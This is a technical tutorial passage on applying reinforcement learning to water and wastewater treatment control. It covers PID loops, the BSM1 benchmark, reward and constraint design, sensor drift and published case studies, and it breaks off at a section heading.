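# Reinforcement learning for water treatment control: building, assuring and validating a learned industrial controller

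## How treatment plants are controlled and where a learning controller fits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to control something by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for each result. Engineers have applied it to chemical dosing, filter cleaning, aeration and pumping at water and wastewater plants, mostly in simulation and recently at a few working sites. Treatment plants already run under several layers of automatic control. Some of their processes respond within a minute and others take weeks, and the inflow never stops long enough for anyone to reset the plant. What a learning controller could add or damage depends on these control layers and delays.

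### From river to tap

A drinking-water plant that draws on a river or lake has to remove particles too fine to settle on their own. Most of them carry a negative surface charge and repel each other. The plant adds a coagulant, usually an aluminium or iron salt, which neutralises the charge so that the particles clump together as a mixer stirs the water. The coagulant dose is the main control action. Too little leaves the water cloudy, which engineers measure as turbidity, and too much wastes chemical and makes extra sludge. The right dose changes with the quality of the incoming water.

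The clumps then settle out or go straight to a filter, which is either a bed of sand or a membrane. As the filter slowly clogs, the pressure across it rises, so the plant periodically runs a backwash, reversing the flow to clean it. The decision at this stage is when to backwash and for how long, and the result shows in the pressure as soon as production restarts. Disinfection comes last, usually with chlorine. Some of the chlorine reacts at once with whatever is still in the water. The rest, the chlorine residual, has to stay high enough to kill microbes in the contact tank and protect the water in the pipes. A new dose shows at the tank outlet only after the water has passed through, typically tens of minutes to a few hours later, and at the far end of the pipe network perhaps days later.

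Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) collected a year of data from a river-fed plant with membrane filters. Staff there typically change the chemical dose no more than once a day. Backwashing happens several times a day and lasts a couple of minutes, and the mixing speed can change continuously. A new dose alters the pressure on the membrane within 30 minutes, and the sensors detect this almost immediately. Overdosing also degrades the filter over months, which is hard to distinguish from other gradual changes in the readings over a season.

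### From sewer to river

Most municipal wastewater plants use activated sludge, a suspension of microbes that feed on the sewage. *Benchmark Simulation Model no. 1 (BSM1)* (Alex, Benedetti and colleagues, 2008) is the standard description for control purposes, and specifies a simulated plant for comparing controllers. The simulated plant treats 18,446 cubic metres a day in five tanks followed by a settler. Water spends roughly 15 hours in the plant (the document gives 14.4 hours, but dividing the plant's volume by its flow gives 15.6).

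Blowers push air into the last three tanks. Bacteria there use the oxygen to break down organic matter, and a slower-growing group converts ammonium to nitrate (nitrification). The first control action is the airflow, which changes dissolved oxygen within minutes. The first two tanks get no air, so bacteria in them use nitrate in place of oxygen and release the nitrogen as gas (denitrification). Denitrification needs nitrate, so a pump returns water from the last tank to the first. The speed of this internal recycle is the second control action. At BSM1's default flows, water crosses the two unaerated tanks in about half an hour, and a typical nitrate analyser takes another ten minutes to show a change.

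Sludge sinks in the settler. Most of it returns to the start of the plant, and a small stream leaves as waste. The waste flow sets the sludge age, the average time a microbe stays in the plant, which is about nine days in BSM1. The plant responds more slowly to a change in this flow than to any other control action. BSM1's nitrifying bacteria have a maximum growth rate one eighth that of the bacteria that eat organic matter, so a plant that wastes too much sludge can lose its nitrifiers, which then take weeks to return. Alex and colleagues run the simulated plant for 100 days before any test, and they advise leaving the waste flow alone during short evaluations. Many plants then disinfect the treated water. According to the University of Michigan's *U.S. Wastewater Treatment* (2026), US plants mostly use chlorine and often remove it before discharge, while ultraviolet light and ozone work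 well but cost more.

### Who controls what

Sensors turn properties of the water into electrical signals. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, reads those signals many times a second, runs its program and drives the pumps, valves and blowers. The program includes interlocks, simple rules such as stopping a pump when its supply tank runs low. It usually also includes the PID controllers, each of which holds one measurement at a target value, the setpoint. With $e$ as the setpoint minus the measurement, a PID controller computes its output as

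$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The three terms respond to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, and an engineer tunes the three gains $K$.

SCADA, the supervisory system, sits above the PLCs. Operators use its screens to monitor the plant, receive alarms and change setpoints, and they work on a longer timescale than any PID loop. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, describe the typical task as comparing two aeration plans for the next 12 to 36 hours. They sort the plant's variables into states (ammonium, nitrate, oxygen), control inputs that the operator sets, and outside disturbances such as inflow and temperature, which a controller can respond to but not choose. Where a hazard justifies the cost, a plant may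 also have safety instrumented functions, which act independently of all these layers.

Some plants automate part of the operator's job. In ammonia-based aeration control, an outer loop measures ammonium and adjusts the oxygen setpoint that an inner PID loop holds. Model predictive control (MPC) normally sits between the operator and the PID loops. Every few minutes, it uses the latest measurements and a model of the process to predict the coming hours under many possible sequences of setpoints. It picks the sequence that best meets its objective within the limits, applies only the first step, and starts over. *A Review of AI-Driven Control Strategies in the Activated Sludge Process* lists one field installation, at a plant serving the equivalent of 500,000 people. The plant used 16% less energy and discharged 8.1% less nitrogen than it did under the default controller. This is only one plant,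 but it means that a learning agent has a stronger alternative to beat than a fixed setpoint.

MPC's weak point is its model. Simethy and colleagues note that mechanistic models of activated sludge need extensive calibration and may be sensitive to conditions at a particular plant.

### One oxygen loop on a busy morning

The last aerated tank in BSM1 holds 1,333 cubic metres, and its controller keeps dissolved oxygen at 2 mg/L. Written as a rate of change, the oxygen balance is

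$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{Q}{V}(S_{in} - S) + K_La\,(8 - S) - R$$

$S$ is the oxygen concentration in the tank, and $S_{in}$ is the concentration in the inflow. $Q/V$ is the flow divided by the tank volume (about 2.9 per hour), 8 mg/L is the saturation level, and $R$ is the rate at which the microbes consume oxygen. $K_La$ is the oxygen transfer coefficient, which increases with more air and which BSM1 caps at 10 per hour.

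The loads and tuning below are invented for illustration. Suppose the inflow also carries 2 mg/L of oxygen and the microbes consume 30 mg/L per hour. The air must supply the same amount, so $K_La \times (8-2) = 30$ and $K_La$ is 5. At seven in the morning, the load rises as the town wakes up, and consumption jumps to 42. Supply now falls short by 12 mg/L per hour, and the oxygen drops by 0.2 mg/L in the first minute. With the blowers unchanged, it would fall towards 0.5 mg/L in under half an hour, and nitrification would slow.

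With a proportional gain of 5, the controller adds 5 to $K_La$ for each mg/L of error. The proportional term alone stops the fall at about 1.7 mg/L, with $K_La$ at 6.5. It can't bring the oxygen all the way back to 2 mg/L because it adds extra air only while there is an error. The integral term removes the remaining error by accumulating it over time, which raises $K_La$ until it reaches 7 and the oxygen is back at 2 mg/L. BSM1's default controllers leave out the derivative term. The simulated oxygen probe has noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 mg/L, which is more than the oxygen falls in the first minute, and a derivative term would react to that noise.

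If a storm pushes consumption beyond 60 mg/L per hour, the airflow reaches its limit, the error persists, and the integral term keeps growing. The blowers would then run at full capacity well after the peak has passed. BSM2-Python's *Aerationcontrol*, the documentation of an open-source implementation of a larger benchmark plant, describes the usual fix, an anti-windup mechanism that checks the output against its limits. Real equipment is also slower than the benchmark's one-minute probe suggests. *Modelling of aeration systems at wastewater treatment plants* reports full-scale experiments at three plants, where the aeration systems took 4 to 5 minutes to respond and about 30 minutes to reach a new steady state.

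Still, this loop and thousands like it work every day, but the PID controller cannot judge whether 2 mg/L is the right target at a given time of day. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Optimize Dissolved Oxygen-Based Control Strategy for Aeration Process* (2021), a tip sheet from the US Department of Energy, gives the usual range as 1 to 2 mg/L. Too little air starves the microbes, while too much wastes energy, makes the sludge settle badly and carries oxygen into tanks that should have none. The best target within that range changes through the day, so adjusting it can save money.

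### The same loop as a learning problem

A reinforcement learning agent could choose the oxygen setpoint every 15 minutes. At each step it receives an observation, such as the oxygen, ammonium, inflow, temperature and time of day, and picks an action, which is the next setpoint. After the plant has run for 15 minutes, the agent receives a reward, for example minus the cost of the electricity, with a further deduction if ammonium in the effluent exceeds BSM1's limit of 4 mg/L. Constrained formulations keep the electricity cost and the ammonium violation separate. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network.

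The agent doesn't maximise the next reward. It maximises the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and its value matters in a treatment plant because some consequences arrive hours or days later. With 15-minute steps, a consequence that arrives 15 hours later is 60 steps away. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for about 0.2% of its size, so the agent would learn to ignore almost everything that happens to the water after it leaves the tank. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it counts for 55%. But even at 0.99, a consequence one sludge age away (nine days, or 864 steps) counts for less than a thousandth of its size, so the agent could run down the sludge with almost no effect on its score.

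The value function $V(s)$ is the return an agent can expect, on average, from situation $s$ onward under its current policy. No one can wait for the infinite future to measure it, so the agent corrects one estimate with the next:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]$$

In an example with invented numbers, the agent's estimate for its present situation is −40. It acts, receives a reward of −2, and arrives in a situation with an estimate of −45. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward and the new situation's estimate imply a value of −2 + 0.99 × (−45) = −46.55 for the original situation, so the old estimate was too high by 6.55. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap to close. At 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to about −40.7. Over many thousands of steps, these updates carry the effect of a bad outcome back to the decisions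 that led to it. This is temporal-difference learning, and its weakness is that each estimate depends on another that may itself be wrong. Janjua and colleagues used the same update on their plant data to predict sensor readings, but not to control the plant.

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, sort the main algorithms by what they learn. (They minimise costs, where most of the field maximises rewards.) Value-based methods learn a value for each action in each situation and pick the action with the highest value, which is simplest when there are few possible actions. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when a high return follows it, though the estimates behind these adjustments are noisy. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) and a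 value function (the critic) together, using the critic to judge the policy's actions. Two widely used algorithms combine a policy with a learned critic, and *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) uses both as its reference methods for controlling fluid flows. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from data that its current policy has just produced and keeps each change to the policy small. Soft actor-critic (SAC) can reuse old data and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

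An agent controlling a treatment plant never sees the full state, meaning everything about the present that affects the future, although all of this theory assumes that it does. The plant that Janjua and colleagues studied produces 480 sensor values every second, but none of them measures upstream snow or a farmer's change of fertiliser. Simethy and colleagues worked with two years of records from Avedøre, a full-scale Danish wastewater plant, in which 43% of the values were missing.

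### Setpoints or actuators

The agent above is a supervisory controller, which changes a setpoint and leaves the existing PID loop and PLC to run the blowers. A direct controller would replace the PID loop and set the blower speed or valve position. Bloor and colleagues make a similar distinction between regulatory control, which holds variables at their setpoints, and setpoint scheduling, which chooses the setpoints for economic reasons. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a mixed design for a simulated chemical reactor, in which a learned function combines the plant's measurements into a single quantity and an ordinary PI controller (a PID without the derivative term) holds that quantity at zero.

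The supervisory arrangement has several advantages for a water utility. The fast loops and interlocks stay in place, and an operator can enter the old setpoint if the agent fails. The agent also works at the timescale where PID control has least to offer. But the arrangement isn't safe by construction, because a PID loop will hold a bad setpoint as reliably as a good one. If the agent sets 0.3 mg/L all night, the loop will hold it there. Direct control lets the agent adjust more of the process, but it removes the PID layer between a bad decision and the water.

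### Why utilities want better control, and what stands in the way

The usual argument for improving control is energy use. The University of Michigan puts aeration at 25 to 60% of a wastewater plant's energy use and pumping at another 10 to 15%. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory says aeration often uses more than half. The Government of Ontario's *5.0 Energy Conservation Measures* cites a 2006 source that puts aeration at about 56% of electricity use at a typical activated sludge plant. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Wastewater* (2022) estimates the national total at 30.2 terawatt-hours a year and notes that treatment plants are often a municipality's largest consumers of electricity.

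EPA, the US environmental regulator, tells water utilities that efficiency practices can save 15 to 30 percent, but this figure covers efficiency measures in general, not just better control. The Berkeley tip sheet gives the example of a hypothetical plant with one 150-horsepower blower, which costs $106,548 a year to run constantly at full speed. Using an oxygen sensor to vary the speed cuts the cost to $89,248, a saving of 16 percent without any learning. A plant with automatic oxygen control already has this saving, so the benefit of a learning agent is only what it saves beyond that.

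The other motives are harder to put a price on. Coagulant and chlorine cost money, and so does the sludge from overdosing. Raw water also changes, sometimes fast. At Janjua and colleagues' plant, the river runs clear and cold under winter ice, then the spring melt brings a surge of turbidity and organic matter, with further surges in early summer, so a dose that suited March can be wrong in April. Small plants often have nobody on site at night. Even when an operator measures oxygen by hand every few hours, as in the tip sheet's example of manual control, the blowers run at the wrong speed between measurements. An agent that adapted the setpoints around the clock would help with all of these problems.

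To learn which setpoints are better, the agent has to try some whose results it doesn't yet know. In the simplest method, it usually picks the action it currently estimates to be best and otherwise picks one at random. With one decision every 15 minutes and a 5% chance of a random choice, it tries about five random setpoints a day. Bad choices are harmless in a video game or a simulator, but at a plant they may release ammonium into a river or, if the agent sets the chlorine dose, affect people's tap water. A cautious agent, however, learns little about the actions it avoids. Slow processes also give it few chances to learn, since a year contains only about 40 sludge ages.

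## Choosing what to control and defining the learning problem

The choice of control loop determines much of the risk before training starts, because loops differ in how much damage a random setpoint can do and how long an agent needs to learn from it. An engineer then has to define the learning problem by choosing what the agent observes, what it may change and how often, and how to combine the plant's aims into one reward.

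### Picking the loop

An engineer can put each candidate loop through five checks.

1. Work out what the loop costs each year, then subtract what ordinary automation would save. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a company that starts with the most expensive loops, namely chemical dosing, pumping and aeration.
2. Ask whether a decision now changes what later decisions can achieve. Where a process settles much faster than prices and conditions change, Bloor and colleagues point out, each setpoint is a separate optimisation problem, and simpler methods can solve it.
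3. Measure the delay by changing the setpoint once and waiting. Liu (2022), in *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this at a pilot plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, which treats the same river water as the town's main plant and sends the result to the drain. After a jump in coagulant from 0 to 10 mL/min, the organic-carbon reading in the filtered water began to move at 30 minutes and levelled off at about three hours.
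4. List everything the loop has to achieve, and find the sensor that measures each item. The Drayton Valley pilot had no sensor for free chlorine in the filtered water, which turned out to matter.
5. Ask what would happen if the agent held the worst permitted setpoint all night, and how long the plant would take to recover. (A proper hazard ranking comes later.)

A loop should pass each check separately, because a weighted score would let a large energy saving make up for a chance of unsafe tap water.

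The table applies the checks to six common loops. The ratings are typical, and a particular plant may differ. Reverse osmosis, which desalination plants depend on, forces salty water through a membrane that holds back the salt.

| Loop | Delay | Measurability | Reversibility | Room for saving | Worst consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coagulant dosing | 30 minutes to 3 hours; days or more for membrane clogging | Good for turbidity, indirect for organic matter | Hours, except for clogged membranes | Moderate, since operators often overdose | Cloudy water that shields microbes from chlorine |
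| Backwash timing | Minutes | Good (pressure and flow) | Good, unless neglect fouls the membrane for good | Modest: energy, water, membrane life | Fouled filters and lost production |
| Aeration | Minutes for oxygen, hours for ammonium | Good for oxygen; ammonium analysers need upkeep | Hours, or weeks if nitrifiers are lost | Large | Ammonium in the river |
| Disinfectant dosing | Up to hours at the tank, days in the pipes | Good at the tank, sparse in the pipes | None once the water has left the plant | Small | Unsafe drinking water |
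| Pumping | Seconds for flow, hours for tank levels | Good | Usually hours | Large where power prices vary | Empty tanks, low pressure, burst pipes |
| Reverse-osmosis pressure | Seconds to minutes for flow, months for fouling | Good for pressure and salinity, indirect for fouling | Poor if the membrane is damaged | Large | Damaged membranes, salty product water |

Backwash timing and pumping are the easiest places to start, and pumping data are often plentiful. For *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023), a utility supplied tank levels, pump flows, power, demand and tariffs at 15-minute intervals from 2019 to 2023, covering six pump and valve stations and six reservoirs. Reverse osmosis uses a lot of energy. Smart Water Magazine gives an industry benchmark of 3.5 kWh per cubic metre and describes a Singapore project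 aiming for less than 2. But *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, a review, notes that many studies test learning agents for membranes only on mathematical models, which may leave out membrane ageing and sensor noise.

Aeration offers the largest savings at many wastewater plants, but its effects are less simple than the table suggests. When Simethy and colleagues changed only the planned control settings in their learned simulator, a higher oxygen setpoint did not always move the predictions in the same direction. They don't treat this as proof of cause and effect, but they note that switching air on and off changes the balance between nitrification, denitrification and the formation of nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. A reward based only on low energy use and low ammonium does not penalize nitrous oxide emissions.

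Chlorine should come last. The possible saving is small, and nobody can call back water that has already reached people's taps.

### Observations and memory

The Drayton Valley pilot produces 473 values at each reading, and most of them are barely related to coagulant dosing. Liu looked at how operators judge the dose and kept 12: the current dose, water temperature, three flow rates, turbidity at three points, organic carbon at three points, and the plant's operating mode. The list omits pH, although the pilot measures it and it affects how well coagulants work. A dose-prediction model described in *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal* includes pH and alkalinity among its eight inputs.

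Some of the most useful observations come from outside the plant, because they give advance warning. Ortiz-Lopez, Bouchard and colleagues found that turbidity at a drinking-water intake followed peaks in river flow by a few hours, while ultraviolet absorbance, a sign of organic matter, followed by a few days. With data from a river gauge, an agent could therefore anticipate both before the intake sensors detect them. *A review of pollution-based real-time modelling and control for sewage systems* describes a sewer-valve agent whose inputs include 24-hour rain and tide forecasts. An agent's observations will always have gaps, and RLCore's chief executive gave WaterWorld the example of a football game, which an operator knows will raise the load but which isn't in the agent's data.

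The encoding of each value also matters. Liu turned the time of day into a sine and a cosine, so that 23:59 and midnight have nearly the same values. Missing readings became zeros, partly because the pilot's software could not tell a missing value from a real zero. Zero turbidity means perfectly clear water, so a dead turbidity sensor would make the water look perfectly clear to the agent. A separate input that marks missing readings would avoid this.

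Even a good set of sensors leaves out part of the plant's state. Coagulant added ten minutes ago is already in the tank, but no downstream sensor shows its effect yet. The agent needs some record of the past, and the simplest is a list of recent observations and actions. If the delay is 10 steps, the list has to include at least the last 10 actions. Liu used a more compact record called a memory trace, which is a running average:

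$$e_t = \tau e_{t-1} + (1-\tau)x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the new observation and $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old ones fade. The value of $\tau$ has to suit the delay. With a step every three minutes, a reading from three hours ago has 0.2% of the weight of the newest one if $\tau = 0.9$, and 30% if $\tau = 0.98$. Liu kept traces of the agent's actions as well as the sensor readings. A recurrent neural network can learn which past information to keep, but it usually needs more data.

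### How often to act, and by how much

Liu's agent initially made a decision every three seconds. A dose took at least 600 steps to affect the filtered water, and by then the agent had taken 599 other actions that might have caused the change. The turbidity and organic-carbon sensors update only every five minutes, so the agent also received the same readings about a hundred times in a row. Its reward didn't improve over 12,000 steps, or ten hours.

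With one decision every three minutes, the first effect arrives after 10 steps. The reward rose in the one run Liu had time for, but Liu warns that luck or cleaner river water could explain the rise. With a 30-minute interval, the effect would show at the next step, but the agent would make only 48 decisions a day and could not react to anything in between. A reasonable starting point is an interval at least as long as the slowest important sensor takes to update, but short enough to fit several decisions into the delay before the first effect.

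The agent's action can be an absolute setpoint, such as "dose 6 mL/min", or a change to the present one. Liu chose changes, partly to spare the dosing pump. At each step, the agent can raise the dose by 0.5 mL/min, lower it by 0.5 or leave it unchanged, within a range of 0 to 10. Small steps can still move the dose far from a safe value because they add up. Twenty upward steps take the dose from zero to the maximum, which takes an hour at three-minute intervals and a minute at three-second intervals.

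A more restrictive design lets the agent add only a bounded correction to the operator's setpoint. If the operator asks for 2 mg/L of oxygen and the agent may add or subtract up to 0.3 mg/L, the setpoint stays between 1.7 and 2.3 mg/L however badly the agent has learned, and a correction of zero restores normal practice. The band also limits the possible saving, so a utility might begin with a narrow one and widen it as evidence accumulates. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes another restricted design, for chemical plants, in which the agent adjusts a recipe of setpoints made of simple ramps and holds. Operators can read the recipe before conventional controllers follow it.

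Whatever the design, someone should check that the agent's action has the intended effect. Liu's first agent mistakenly wrote its dose to the control system address for the maximum permitted dose. The pilot plant calculates the actual dose by dividing the requested dose by that maximum, so lowering the maximum raised the actual dose.

### Rewards as prices

Liu's first reward had two terms, a charge for coagulant and a penalty for turbidity above 0.3 NTU (the standard turbidity unit). In the winter of 2021 the river ran clean under ice and snow, and the filtered water stayed below that limit with no coagulant at all. In all five runs the agent learned to stop dosing, which was the best possible policy for that reward. But coagulant also removes organic matter, which would otherwise react with chlorine and leave less of it for disinfection. The reward ignored this, and Liu added it after talking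 to the plant's engineers and operators:

$$r = A(\text{turbidity}) + B(\text{light}) - 0.1 \times \text{dose}$$

$A$ is zero below 0.1 NTU. At 0.1 NTU it drops to −5, then falls by 111 for each additional NTU. $B$ has the same shape and applies when less than 90% of ultraviolet light passes through the water. Low transmission is a sign of organic matter, and measuring it is a rough substitute for the missing chlorine sensor. The maximum dose of 10 mL/min carries a penalty of 1 per step, so the penalty for a breach is always at least five times as large.

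Delay can eliminate that margin. If an agent acts every three seconds, an effect half an hour away is 600 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Liu used in the first experiment, that effect counts for 0.24% of its size. The turbidity penalty at the top of the sensor's range, about 105, would then weigh only 0.25 against the 1 that the agent saves by not dosing now, so the agent would do best to stop dosing and accept the breach. With three-minute steps, even the smallest penalty, 5, still weighs 4.5, so dosing is the better choice.

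The same problem can arise without delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ammonia in the effluent is about to exceed its limit by 1 mg/L. Extra aeration would prevent the breach at a cost of 40 units an hour, but the engineer has set the penalty for the breach at 30 units an hour. The agent loses 10 units an hour less by allowing the breach, so the better it learns, the more reliably it will do so.

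With a penalty of this kind, the agent breaches the limit whenever compliance costs more than the penalty. Raising the penalty to 50 solves the problem at current electricity prices, but if they rise by half, aeration costs 60 and the agent has reason to breach the limit again. A penalty of 5,000 would stop deliberate breaches at any likely electricity price, but the agent might then over-aerate to stay far from the limit, and rare, very large penalties make learning unstable. Bloor and colleagues likewise warn that suitable penalty coefficients can be hard to find and don't guarantee compliance.

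Fixed weights are still common. *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* (2025), a study of predictive control on BSM1, defines the quantity to minimize as an effluent pollution index plus 0.3 times an operating cost index. A controller should therefore accept one more unit of pollution whenever that cuts the operating index by more than about 3.3. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia and Francon (2026) instead evolved a range of chlorine-injection policies for a simulated pipe network, each with a different trade-off, so the utility can choose among them.

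### Limiting the average

A constrained Markov decision process takes the breach out of the reward and gives it a limit of its own. At each step the agent receives a reward $r_t$, such as minus the electricity cost, and separately a cost $c_t$, such as the number of mg/L by which ammonia exceeds its limit. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

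$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]$$

$J$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected discounted total of the cost, and $d$ is the most the engineer will accept. The usual method of solution, Lagrangian relaxation, combines the two again with a price $\lambda$ that the algorithm learns:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \left[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\right]$$

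Training alternates between two updates. The agent improves its policy with $\lambda$ held fixed, exactly as if $\lambda$ were an ordinary penalty. Then the algorithm adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, $\lambda$ tends to rise while the policy violates the constraint and to fall when it doesn't.

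In the ammonia illustration, suppose $\lambda$ starts at 30, the limit is an average excess of 0.1 mg/L, and $\eta$ is 5. To keep the numbers simple, this example uses an hourly average instead of the discounted total. The agent breaches by 1 mg/L, which is 0.9 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 4.5. After three such updates $\lambda$ is 43.5, breaching costs more than aerating, and the agent aerates. The excess is then zero, which is 0.1 under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.5 per update. Eight updates later it is 39.5, and the agent breaches again. From then on the agent breaches in one update out of ten, so the average excess is exactly 0.1 mg/L.

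Real training runs behave similarly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the standard update is integral control, because $\lambda$ accumulates past violations. Like a PID loop with only its integral term, it responds late, overshoots and oscillates. They added proportional and derivative terms, which damped the oscillations on a set of simulated robot tasks. The convergence proofs they cite for the standard method also assume that $\lambda$ changes more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many policies that break the limit before $\lambda$ is large enough to correct them. This is a strong reason to train in a simulator. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) does so, and its multipliers rise gradually as the agent learns to respect temperature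 limits on a heat exchanger.

A policy can meet a constraint on average excess and still do serious harm. An average excess limit of 0.1 mg/L permits an excess of 10 mg/L for one hour in every hundred, as long as the other 99 have no excess, and that one hour may be enough to harm fish in the river. Bloor and colleagues call meeting a constraint on expected totals statistical safety, and consider it insufficient for most engineering systems.

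Good averages can also hide breaches in practice. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), an agent that ran a university's chillers raised their average efficiency (a coefficient of performance of 8.81, against 8.03 for the existing rules). But it let the chiller load fall below the allowed minimum more often than the rules did, though only briefly and when cooling demand was low.

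### Limiting the probability, or every step

A chance constraint limits how often a breach may happen. It requires the plant to be within its limits at each step with a probability of at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{within limits at step } t) \ge 1 - \delta$$

This rules out a policy that exceeds the limit slightly all the time, which an average might allow. But it does not limit the size of a breach. If $\delta$ is 1%, the plant may still breach for about 88 hours a year, and the 10 mg/L hour counts the same as an hour that exceeds the limit by 0.01 mg/L. A limit on the mean of the worst 1% of hours, known as conditional value at risk, would take the size of breaches into account.

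The period a constraint covers also matters. With a decision every 15 minutes and a 1% chance of a breach at each, the chance of at least one breach in a day is 62% if the breaches are independent. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of any breach over the whole period. Bloor and colleagues describe a method for training policies to meet joint constraints with high probability by using back-offs, which means training the agent to a stricter limit than the real one, for example 3.5 mg/L of ammonium where the limit is 4. The size of the back-off depends on how uncertain the process is, so a poor estimate of that uncertainty makes the stated probability wrong.

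A hard per-step limit allows no breaches. Nobody can guarantee one for water quality, because a storm or an industrial discharge can overwhelm a plant that is already aerating at full capacity. Hard limits on the agent's own actions are straightforward, such as never setting the oxygen setpoint below 1 mg/L or never changing the dose by more than a set amount. Most plants will need hard limits on actions, chance constraints on hourly water quality, and average constraints where the discharge permit sets a monthly average. Training alone doesn't enforce a hard limit, so separate software has to check every action as the controller runs.

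### Slow harm and drifting sensors

Every method so far assumes that the reward and cost include all the harm that matters, but membrane fouling is often missing from both. Liu notes that excess coagulant clogs the membrane but that the effect may take days to appear. With three-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, harm one day away counts for less than 1% of its size. Adding the price of a new membrane to the reward on the day of replacement would therefore have almost no effect.

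The engineer can instead penalize the agent for harm at the time it causes it. Suppose, for illustration, that a membrane costs 100,000 units and lasts five years, and that each day of overdosing shortens its life by one day. The reward should then subtract about 55 units for each such day. This penalty is hard to set because few plants have measured how much overdosing shortens membrane life. A more direct signal is the membrane's resistance just after each backwash, since any rise there comes from fouling that the backwash failed to remove.

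Liu's design for the backwash agent partly accounts for fouling, because its formula adds up the power used for filtering and backwashing. A clogged membrane needs more pressure, and so more power. However, the formula as printed has no minus sign, so an agent that maximised it as a reward would learn to waste power.

Rewards also depend on sensors, which drift. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, list sensor drift, rainfall, temperature and the state of the filter among the reasons why conditions at Drayton Valley change over time. If an ammonium analyser gradually comes to read 0.5 mg/L too low, water at 4.4 mg/L registers as 3.9 and the penalty disappears. A PID loop would receive the same wrong reading, but a learning agent would also change its policy to use less air, because each reduction now appears to carry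 no penalty. The recorded reward would steadily improve. Only an independent measurement, such as a laboratory sample or a second analyser, can reveal the problem, and the reward calculation should stop using a sensor that disagrees with it.

Filtering out noise can create a similar blind spot. Liu smoothed the turbidity signal with a running average and discarded any reading more than two standard deviations (0.054 NTU) from that average. This removes brief spikes, but if turbidity jumped from 0.05 to 0.3 NTU and stayed there, the filter would reject every new reading, the average would never move, and the agent would keep receiving the reward for clean water.

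### From dosing advice to live setpoints

*Reinforcement learning-based DSS for coagulant and disinfectant dosage selection* (Álvarez Díez, Pena Rois and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to define drinking-water dosing as a learning problem. Its decision support system (DSS) recommends coagulant and chlorine doses for the current raw water, including during heavy rain and when salt water enters the source. Choosing the two doses together makes sense because organic matter that the coagulant doesn't remove uses up chlorine. The paper also includes a retraining procedure to adapt the system to each plant. An earlier system, described in *Development of an Environmental Decision Support System for Enhanced Coagulation*, suggested a pH and a coagulant dose using a fitted statistical model, without reinforcement learning.

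The team developed and validated it on a replica of a treatment plant, then gave it to experienced staff at a working plant for comment. This design is cautious because a bad recommendation does no harm unless a person applies it. The evidence is limited, however, because staff opinions can expose foolish advice but can't show that the recommended doses would have produced better water. The team called the results promising as a first approach and said that future versions might need more measurements of the raw water.

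Later projects have mostly kept the agent in a supervisory role. *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* presents an agent that advises on how much grease and sludge to feed a digester, a tank in which microbes turn waste into gas. Its developers tested it in simulation and against recorded plant data. Coblin and colleagues study an agent at Drayton Valley that only predicts sensor readings.

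RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, an undated company page, describes an agent that changes coagulant setpoints at the town's drinking-water plant by itself, within limits that the operators manage. The company claims a 13% cut in chemical costs and says the average response time fell from 12 hours to one, which it calls a 95% improvement, although the reduction is about 92%. These are the vendor's own figures, and the page doesn't explain how the company allowed for changes in the river between the periods it compares.

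## Training and comparing controllers in simulation

An agent that learns by trying setpoints will try some bad ones, so it needs somewhere safe to train. Much of the wastewater research has used the simulation benchmark BSM1, which gives every research group the same plant, weather and scoring formulas. Alex and colleagues explain that published improvements were hard to judge because researchers often hadn't properly described their baseline control. Much of the reinforcement learning work still has this problem.

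### The plant inside BSM1

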